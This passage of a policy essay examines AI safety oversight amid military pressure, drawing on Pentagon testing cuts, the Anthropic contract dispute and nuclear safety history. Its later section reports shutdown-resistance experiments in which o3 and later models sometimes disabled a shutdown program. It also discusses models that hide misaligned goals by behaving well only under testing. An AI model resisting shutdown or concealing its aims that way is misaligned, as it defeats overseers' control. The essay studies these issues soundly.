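The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is much more critical. The Biden memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses needing extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the new order has nothing comparable. The Small Wars Journal (2026) summary likewise notes that Trump kept human accountability but dropped the requirement for several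 layers of review before deployment.

EPIC's objection is about rights and privacy, but it matters for alignment too. A compulsory review gives someone a chance to catch a bad model before anyone uses it. Accountability comes later, when a commander has to answer for what the model did, and that is too late if the failure can't be reversed.

### The weapons directive and the testing methods

Memorandum 11 left two of the most important details to later documents: a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and a set of standard testing methods. The directive dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. The deadlines for the new documents were 3 September and 3 October 2026. By early December the Pentagon had apparently published neither. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the White House order allows for classified testing methods and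 calls for publication only "where appropriate". But outsiders cannot yet check what tests a system must pass to count as "reliable" or "controllable".

The existing directive would not settle the matter. It contains oversight procedures for weapons such as guided missiles and drones, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive has no specific testing protocols for newer AI. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated, since people disagree even about what an autonomous weapon is.

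The directive is also only department policy, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it. A bill in the Senate would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, and would require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share its AI safety tests with Congress. NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. If it passed, the board could not waive the rules it covers.

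### Cuts to the operational test office

The department already has an independent office that checks whether equipment works. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The armed services test their own weapons, but the office oversees those tests and reports directly to the Secretary and Congress, so that a service eager for a new weapon is not the only judge of it.

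In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a large cut to the Pentagon's testing office. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025) quotes him blaming "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Defense News) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

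Accounts of how many people the office lost use different starting points. It had 94 staff in May 2025, most of them civilians. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, citing the GAO, wrote to Hegseth that authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The civilian posts in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 just before the order, 30 just after it, and 45 in January 2026, a small recovery that the letter leaves out.

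The office's funding has changed differently from its staffing. The order was supposed to cut its budget by almost 80 per cent, but Congress provided only about 4 per cent less for 2026 than the year before. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) shows a deeper cut in the request for 2027.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | $348.7 million | $336.1 million | $112.4 million |
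| All military research, development and testing | $143.3 billion | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion |

The request would cut the test budget by two-thirds while total spending on research, development and testing rose by about 63 per cent. Congress may refuse again. It had already passed a law telling the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties.

The GAO also found that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, and the loss of staff was only one of several reasons. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Some of the remaining staff told the auditors they were overseeing weapons they lacked the expertise to assess. Others warned that the services might use fast-track routes to avoid legally required tests.

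Rank also mattered. The office lost the senior civilians who could deal with military leaders on more equal terms, according to the Office of Senator Warren letter. The GAO found that this affected how relevant the services thought the office was to their decisions. A tester with less standing can still record a warning but is less likely to get a programme to wait while it is checked.

Outsiders can no longer easily read the warnings either. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website.

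Some former officials are less worried. They said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still run their own tests. The GAO agreed that the changes streamlined some processes. The office also works mainly with weapons, so the cut is little direct evidence about anyone's ability to test a language model for deception. But it is relevant to whether a department in a hurry will keep paying for an independent check. Memorandum 11 calls for more testing and a new AI test range, but two months earlier the same administration had asked to cut the existing test office by two-thirds.

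### Whether military demand lowers the standard

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race is weakening older safety standards. Engineers of safety-critical systems work to risk thresholds, or limits on how likely a failure of a given severity may be. In civil aviation, for example, they must show that a catastrophic failure is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI has no agreed limits of this kind. Khlaaf and West think AI companies and safety organizations have instead adopted vaguer terms and weaker tests of their own, which make it easier for the military to adopt models that would not meet the standards for other defence equipment. They expect a race to the bottom that would harm national security.

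Hegseth's undefined "imperfect alignment" is the kind of term they object to. An engineer cannot tell how misaligned a model would have to be before the memorandum's trade-off stopped applying.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about changes to Directive 3000.09 because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have reason to want reliability, since an unreliable weapon can kill their own troops or fail when they need it.

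But soldiers in Vietnam also wanted reliable rifles, and the army still gave them M16s that malfunctioned. The people who suffer from a fault often don't decide when a weapon is ready. Horowitz's argument also works best for faults that appear in use, such as a drone missing its target, because these give operators a reason to complain. A model that conceals a fault would satisfy its operators.

Khlaaf and West's remedy has a similar weakness. Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from the known behaviour of parts and long experience of flight. There is no such record for hidden misaligned goals, so a numerical threshold could give false confidence about the failures that matter most in AGI. A threshold would be more useful for ordinary errors in the models agencies buy today.

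### A supplier that set limits

In his January memorandum, Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. That requirement led to the dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude models.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

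Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite rulings. In late August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas found it reasonable to fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it.

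The department has a serious argument that a commander cannot plan around a tool if its maker might change what it will do. Many people would also rather have elected officials than company executives decide which military uses are acceptable. Nguyen points out that the dispute leaves open who should decide, and suggests Congress.

The dispute was over how the military may use a model, not over alignment research or a delay for testing. Anthropic's limits would not have made Claude better aligned. But Katsas accepted the concern that a supplier might design a model to decline certain tasks, and that concern could extend to safety measures. A company might train a model to stop and ask for confirmation when its instructions seem to conflict, and an official might see that as a defect or a hidden veto. Memorandum 11 generally requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly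 act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Other suppliers will know what happened to Anthropic when they decide which safeguards to insist on.

Anthropic could at least refuse and take the government to court in public, and it kept its company and its models. The head of a government-owned laboratory could only object up the chain of command or resign.

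## What nuclear programmes did when safety and readiness conflicted

Hegseth's orders and Memorandum 11 apply mostly to AI that companies have already built. The best evidence of how security agencies handle safety when they build dangerous technology themselves comes from nuclear programmes. American agencies produced both the atomic bomb and the reactors that power warships, largely in secret and under pressure from a rival, yet the two programmes have very different safety records.

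One explanation is that agencies invest in safety when an accident would visibly destroy a capability they need, but resist safeguards that threaten readiness, the ability to use a weapon as soon as someone orders it. If this is right, how a state project treats alignment depends on which of these situations alignment resembles.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of a small group of physicists planning the bomb at Berkeley, asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nuclei, the reaction could spread around the world.

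J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that they discussed it at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Meanwhile the physicist Hans Bethe worked through the problem on paper. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, an interview recorded in 1991, Bethe recalled finding that such a reaction was "just incredibly unlikely".

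The calculation compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast the air loses energy through X-rays from hot electrons. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate that exaggerated the danger, and the losses still exceeded the gains.

The best-known written version, Los Alamos report LA-602 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, 13 months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test. Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war, and Bethe said the answer was clear before the test. But LA-602 called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. Experiments in the early 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than assumed in the report. Security rules kept officials from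 telling the experimenters directly why they wanted the data.

Many accounts add that Compton set a limit on the risk. Nautilus traces this to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, in which Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan's summary of the same article gives a figure nine times smaller, one in three million, and presents it as a calculated result. Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all. The number first appeared 14 years after the test and is reported in conflicting versions, so it is poor evidence that anyone used a threshold in 1945.

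The calculation could not account for the chance that it was itself wrong. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, examined this problem in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously, but notes that secrecy prevented any outside review and that they had reasons to want a reassuring answer. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists made a serious error in a similar field when they assumed that one form of lithium in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. The bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Ord thinks the ignition question needed a second, independent team and a "red team" to argue against going ahead.

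The case fits the hypothesis, but it was an easy test because a mistake would have destroyed the United States along with everyone else, and the check took some physicists' time without delaying the bomb. Compton later said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, but the calculations meant he never had to make that choice.

### Building the bomb after Germany had given up

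Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Germany had given its programme low priority in 1942, but the Americans did not know this. Ord writes that in 1943 some of the project's leading scientists began theoretical work on poisoning an enemy with radioactive material because they were afraid Germany might do it first.

In late 1944 American investigators following the army into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down, although in the race models a front runner whose rival drops out can take every precaution and still win.

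Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that he had already been shocked in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. When the physicist James Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file of spying accusations against Rotblat. Rotblat proved the accusations false, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

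Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. When he asked others why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

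The war with Japan gave the project a serious reason to continue, but this new purpose had replaced the one that persuaded people to join. This casts some doubt on Aschenbrenner's expectation that the United States would use a comfortable lead to work on alignment, because the Manhattan Project's leaders found other reasons to hurry even after gaining an enormous lead over the rival they had been racing.

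### Fallout from the Trinity test

One of those reasons was diplomacy. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves ordered the test for 16 July so that Truman would know whether he had a bomb. Forecasters expected better weather on 18 and 19 July.

The weather mattered because rain could bring radioactive dust down on people living nearby. Weeks earlier, the Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee had warned of a "definite danger" that dust would fall on towns and force an evacuation. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, reports that Groves agreed to radiation monitoring and an evacuation plan to avoid legal trouble, but cared more about secrecy. The army had soldiers and vehicles ready, and a press release that would have blamed gas shells in an exploding ammunition dump.

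Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved evacuating residents only if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens. The daily limit was 0.1, so they could have absorbed 600 days' exposure at that limit before anyone moved them. The monitors also measured only radiation from outside the body, not what people might breathe in or swallow.

A storm arrived on the night of the Trinity test. In *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Los Alamos historian Alan Carr examines the decision about when to fire. Firing at 4:00 a.m. as planned would have contaminated much of the surrounding area, but after a long postponement Truman would have entered the Potsdam talks without knowing whether the bomb worked. The project's leaders waited until about 5:30 that morning. More people would be awake to see the flash by then, so Carr concludes that the leaders sacrificed security for safety and politics.

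A few days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" across a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. The planners had overlooked several families, including a couple living with their grandson near a place the monitors called Hot Canyon. Doctors quietly visited them over the following months and judged them healthy. Nobody noticed at the time that girls at a nearby camp had also received dangerous doses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reports that a 1947 letter to Warren raised concerns about infant deaths along the path of the fallout, and accuses the government of negligence and a cover-up.

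Researchers still disagree about the effects of low-level radiation. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute attributed nearly 10 per cent of thyroid cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population to the fallout, but only 0.3 per cent of all cancers. Congress did not extend compensation to people living downwind in New Mexico until 2025.

The hypothesis is incomplete because it covers only an accident's consequences for the agency. The fallout had almost none for the Manhattan Project, because the bomb worked and the people harmed were outsiders who didn't know about it. Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the project who later pioneered risk analysis, thought that autocracies and military organizations give too much weight to the survival of the regime and too little to harm to individuals, according to Khlaaf and Myers West.

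### Locks and safer warheads

Military planners want a nuclear weapon to always work when the President orders its use, and never to explode otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. The two demands conflict because most safeguards add a part that can fail. If a lock jams once in a thousand uses, a war in which 1,000 weapons are used would lose one to a jammed lock on average. A commander can allow for that loss in a war plan, but not for the theft or accident that the lock might prevent.

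In December 1960 a group from Congress toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. Agnew and engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of weapons, promoted a coded lock, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

Many officers objected that the code might arrive too late, or that a Soviet attack might kill the people who held it. Their concern was reasonable, since an enemy might be less afraid of weapons it could disable by destroying Washington. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, resisted locks for years, and the Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that Strategic Air Command had set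 its missile codes to eight zeros, but the Air Force denies this.

Strategic Air Command also kept some armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy its whole fleet on the ground. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

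In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted to stop the flights, but the Air Force won a compromise that only reduced their number. Two years later a B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland and spread plutonium across the sea ice. The armed flights ended only after that crash, when missiles had already made them less important.

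In the 1970s Sandia engineers developed a safer electrical system for nuclear weapons. It has a strong switch that stays open until it receives a distinctive signal, and a weak part that fails early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the strong switch can fail. Sandia's Robert Peurifoy spent years pressing the military services to add the system to older weapons or retire them, but the services generally preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

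Congress eventually asked for an outside opinion from a panel of three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell. In December 1990 the panel reported that about half the stockpile had the safer electrical system and about a quarter had insensitive explosive, which fire or impact is unlikely to set off. New computer models also suggested that an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely with some warheads than anyone had thought. The panel was especially concerned about the Navy's W88 warhead, which sits close to the rocket fuel in a Trident missile. The Navy, which still uses a more sensitive explosive in the W88, chose it because the safer kind is heavier for the same power and would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads.

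The services' resistance fits the second half of the hypothesis. But an accidental nuclear explosion in North Carolina would probably have turned the public against the bombers, so the first half should have applied as well. Even so, the services gave more weight to the regular burden of a safeguard than to an unlikely disaster. Their defenders can point out that the United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, though Goldsboro suggests that this was partly luck.

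### Naval reactors and the loss of the Thresher

The Navy's reactor programme is the best counterexample. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it from the late 1940s until 1982 and made his office responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. He interviewed officers himself and trained crews on working land-based reactors. He worried that one serious accident in a harbour would end public acceptance of nuclear ships.

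Rickover sometimes gave up performance. In the late 1950s the Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine Seawolf, but the reactor leaked and was hard to repair, so he replaced it with a pressurized-water reactor. The Soviet Navy later built Alfa-class submarines with liquid-metal reactors, which were faster than any American submarine. Rickover's choice also helped readiness, because a submarine with a broken reactor cannot fight. The US Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

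The Navy took less care over the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe had probably burst. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested some of its brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 per cent of those below standard. Testing the rest would have delayed the submarine, and the workers did not do it.

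Within two months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a safety programme covering the parts that keep water out of a submarine and bring it to the surface if it floods. Builders must document that each of these parts meets the standard, and inspectors from outside the construction programme check that evidence. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive until it was certified, which was a real loss of capability.

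| Period | US submarines lost in non-combat accidents | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to April 1963 | 16 | One every three years |
| Since SUBSAFE began | 1 (the Scorpion, 1968) | One in more than 60 years |

The Scorpion lacked full SUBSAFE certification because the Navy had postponed some of the work to get the submarine back to sea. Nobody has established why it sank. Better technology must explain part of the improvement, since many of the boats lost early on were primitive. Even so, the improvement is large, and the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended both naval programmes to NASA as models.

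The Soviet Navy's record complicates this explanation. It needed its submarines as much as the US Navy did, and a reactor accident would have disabled them just as visibly. But it rushed its first nuclear missile submarine, K-19, into service without a backup cooling system. When the main system failed in 1961, sailors improvised a replacement in intense radiation, and eight of them died within weeks. More reactor accidents followed. A strong interest in avoiding accidents was evidently not enough without someone like Rickover, who had the authority to insist on safety.

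### Sagan's two theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared two explanations of such records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High reliability theory holds that an organization can run dangerous technology with almost no accidents if its leaders put safety first, provide backups, train staff thoroughly and learn from mistakes. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, predicts that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread too fast for anyone to step in. Backups can increase the danger by adding complexity and encouraging people to take more risks.

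Sagan tested both theories on the control of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. One of his examples is from October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what was probably a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring error at a base in Wisconsin, the alarm sent pilots there running to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them on the runway.

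Rickover's programme met most of the conditions of high reliability theory. He had one overriding priority, and his crews ran their reactors every day, so they soon found out when something was wrong. Strategic Air Command had to be both safe and ready for war within minutes, and it could never rehearse a nuclear war in full. Sagan also thought that the military's secrecy and fear of blame made it harder to learn from near misses.

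Normal accident theory still explains part of the Thresher's loss. The reactor's automatic protection system probably shut it down, as designed, and left the crew without the power they needed to drive the submarine to the surface.

### Which kind of problem alignment is

Katzke and Futerman warn that a state that loses control of its own superintelligence would itself be in danger. An agency that understood this would want alignment for its own protection, which is a reason to expect Rickover's kind of caution. Memorandum 11 already treats steerability as a military need.

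Strategic Air Command didn't want a nuclear explosion in North Carolina, but it resisted particular safeguards that reduced readiness. Many alignment measures would also reduce readiness. A long test delays deployment. An emergency stop might trip in the middle of a battle, or an enemy might learn to trigger it. Officers raised similar objections to coded locks. The Department of War's demand for models that rarely refuse and its fear that Anthropic might alter Claude reflect the same kind of concern.

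"Alignment" therefore covers several problems that an agency would probably treat differently.

| Problem | Nearest nuclear case | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system disobeys orders or breaks down in ordinary use | Naval reactors | Pay to prevent it |
| A stop control or approval step could block a system in wartime | Coded locks | Resist or weaken the control |
| Errors harm outsiders while the system does its job | Trinity fallout | Tolerate the harm |
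| A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it | Igniting the atmosphere | Check, if the check is quick |

The last problem matters most for loss of control, and the nuclear precedent for it is only partly reassuring. In 1942, Teller's colleagues understood fusion well enough to calculate a worst case in a few weeks, so they never had to ask for a delay. Alignment researchers would have to ask for one because they have no theory that would let them do a similar calculation.

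Engineers dealing with hidden misalignment would also lack the feedback that made naval reactors safe. Instruments can detect an overheating reactor, but a model that behaves well only during tests will pass the tests meant to catch it. The Navy had lost 16 submarines by the time it created SUBSAFE. An AGI project might get useful warnings from weaker systems that misbehave too clumsily to hide it, if its managers took those warnings as seriously as the Navy took the loss of the Thresher, but it could not count on surviving a failure of its most capable system.

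Ord also points out that people mean opposite things by a "conservative" assumption. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions. A security agency can also be conservative by assuming the worst about its enemy, which is an argument for speed.

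### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Although Gibbons compared the heads of AI companies to a President ordering a nuclear launch, she thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear launch kills people directly, while she expects the harm from AI to come later, when malicious people use models that companies have released. She quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

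Her objection is strongest for misuse of commercial models, where the example of weapons locked in a bunker is a poor guide to policy. It is weaker for loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory before any release. A secret state project would also remove much of the difference she describes, because having no public release and a small group of cleared staff would make it more like Los Alamos than today's AI companies are.

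Khlaaf and Myers West call the parallels between AI and nuclear proliferation largely unfounded, partly because AI automates tasks or supports decisions and is not itself a weapon. They still use nuclear history to criticize the AI industry. Starr developed his risk thresholds during the arms race with the Soviet Union, and he proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude from this that competition with a rival does not justify abandoning firm limits.

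The history of the weapons themselves is less encouraging. In 1968 the Pentagon set its own limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident. These limits had little effect until someone could force the services to meet them. For two decades afterwards, the services kept older weapons that Sandia's engineers doubted were safe enough.

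Ord himself warned in 2022 against treating the development of the atomic bomb as a guide to how AI will develop. He noted that the world was not on the brink of total war, that AI was not a weapon, and that companies might do most of the work, so he hoped to avoid the same kind of arms race. Companies still do most of the work, but the Secretary of War has since told his staff to judge AI risks as if the country were at war, and a state project would also end the companies' independence.

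## What classification would do to alignment research

Alignment researchers can't calculate a worst case as the wartime physicists did, so their confidence in a result depends largely on whether other people have tried to prove it wrong. Many of those people work outside the organization that built the model, and classification would keep most of them out. A 2025 dispute about whether AI models resist being switched off shows what these outsiders contribute.

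### A shutdown test, in the open and in secret

In July 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown program to keep working. It did so in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown. At face value, this looked like an early sign of loss of control.

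Palisade didn't need anyone's permission to run the test, because OpenAI sold access to o3. To test a classified model, its researchers would first need security clearances, which often take months and which foreign citizens generally cannot get. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, is considering a similar rule for AI companies, which would require clearances for sensitive cryptography research that uses AI (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, December 2026). The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that security experts worry foreign staff could lose access even to research they wrote themselves.

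Palisade also decided for itself what to publish. Researchers in a classified project could tell their managers about a failure, but would need a reviewer's approval to tell the public. Reviewers have a reason to refuse, since they may be blamed for a leak but rarely for being too strict. Resigning would not free the researchers to publish, since American intelligence staff usually have to submit relevant writing for review for the rest of their lives.

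Later in July, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Palisade had told o3 to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that the shutdown took priority, o3 complied every time. In a compartmentalized project, a second team might never hear about the first team's test. If it did, it would still have to persuade a manager that its work required access to the model.

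After more tests, Palisade reported in September that several newer models sometimes disabled the shutdown program even when plainly instructed not to, and that the rate depended heavily on the wording. The critics had corrected the explanation for o3's behaviour, but the problem persisted.

The correction came from reading a few sentences of instructions that Palisade had published. An official who read only in a one-page summary that the model resisted shutdown in 7 per cent of runs could not have noticed the ambiguity in those instructions. Secrecy can therefore cause false alarms as well as false reassurance, and leaders who have paused for a false alarm may be slower to pause for the next warning.

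The right fix also depends on the explanation. A developer who thinks a model is trying to survive has to look for a hidden goal, whereas one who thinks conflicting instructions confused it can train it to rank them. Because the test was public, other companies could try it on their own models. If the finding had been classified, they might have gone on selling models with the same fault. A classified project would still benefit from open research, since its staff could read what outsiders published about weaker models. But it would lose outside criticism of its own strongest model, where a hidden fault could do the most harm.

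Rival companies can also provide that criticism. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3, the model that had looked dangerous in Palisade's test, better aligned than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse. A single merged project would have no domestic rival to test its models in this way.

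### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo's warning about secret AGI, in his essay for the AI Futures Project, depends on several premises, some much better supported by evidence than others.

Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for as long as they can, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and enemies who might shut them down. Some evidence supports this forecast. He notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. An AGI project would also need fewer people than earlier secret projects, since AI would do much of the work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a more recent case. In talks that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials about surprisingly fast progress on mathematics that could help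 to break encryption, and this stayed secret for months. Kokotajlo accepts that he would be wrong if an AGI had to learn from millions of customers, because its makers could hardly hide that.

He infers that only a few dozen people would judge whether the system was aligned, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to act on. The inference is reasonable if access is tightly compartmented, but the number is a guess, and a government could give security clearances to several hundred alignment researchers.

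Kokotajlo thinks it would not want to add experts, because each one could leak information. The NSA's plan is evidence that officials reason this way about code-breaking, but weaker evidence that they would do so about alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research, but called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong.

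Another premise is that the leaders would be poor judges of what they were told. Kokotajlo points out that the President lacks the technical knowledge to evaluate a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But presidents regularly decide technical matters on advice, and they can do it well if they hear from the advisers who disagree. His more troubling point is that the people in charge would have approved the alignment methods themselves, and would not want to believe that they had been taking huge risks.

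The last premise, that serious failures would go unnoticed, is the most speculative. Besides hidden goals and good behaviour that breaks down in new conditions, Kokotajlo lists three less familiar kinds of misalignment. A system might learn a concept slightly different from the one its makers had in mind. It might pursue the intended goals but cause disastrous side effects that nobody foresaw. Or it might reflect its makers' vices, such as vanity or carelessness about risk. Outsiders could help most with side effects and vices, because insiders tend to share the assumptions behind them.

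Kokotajlo's rough percentages for these outcomes are hard to use because he gives seven figures for six outcomes, and they add up to 95%. But his case for openness doesn't depend on the exact figures. It requires only that outsiders would catch some important mistakes that insiders miss, and the shutdown dispute is modest evidence that they do.

### How open the companies are now

AI companies already keep their best models and methods secret, so classification could remove only the openness that is left. How much alignment research on current models is open depends on what a researcher wants to examine, and there is no agreed measure of it.

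| What outsiders might examine | Companies in 2026 | A classified project | Kokotajlo's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Anyone can send prompts | There may be none | Anyone can send prompts |
| Models in internal use | A few chosen testers | Cleared reviewers only | At least 10,000 monitored researchers |
| Weights of the strongest models | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Safety arguments | Whatever the company publishes | Whatever a reviewer approves | A public safety case, kept up to date |
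| Criticism from staff | Limited by contracts and company rules | A crime if it reveals secrets | Allowed without prior approval |

Outsiders can therefore do a good deal of research on released models, though mostly by prompting them and reading the answers. They can do very little on the strongest models. Companies may also hold back some capabilities of a model they release. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

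Classification would make the largest difference after this initial period. A company usually releases a model within months because it needs customers, and anyone can then check what the company claimed about it. A state project doesn't need customers and might never release its model. Its staff could also be imprisoned for revealing classified information, whereas a company can sue an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement.

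Official secrecy already affects AI companies. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an Axios report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which Axios likened to "a secret regulatory regime". These decisions may have been sensible, and they are evidence that security officials sometimes slow AI down. But outsiders don't know which faults the officials found or whether they let worse ones through.

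### Publishing the safety case and guarding the weights

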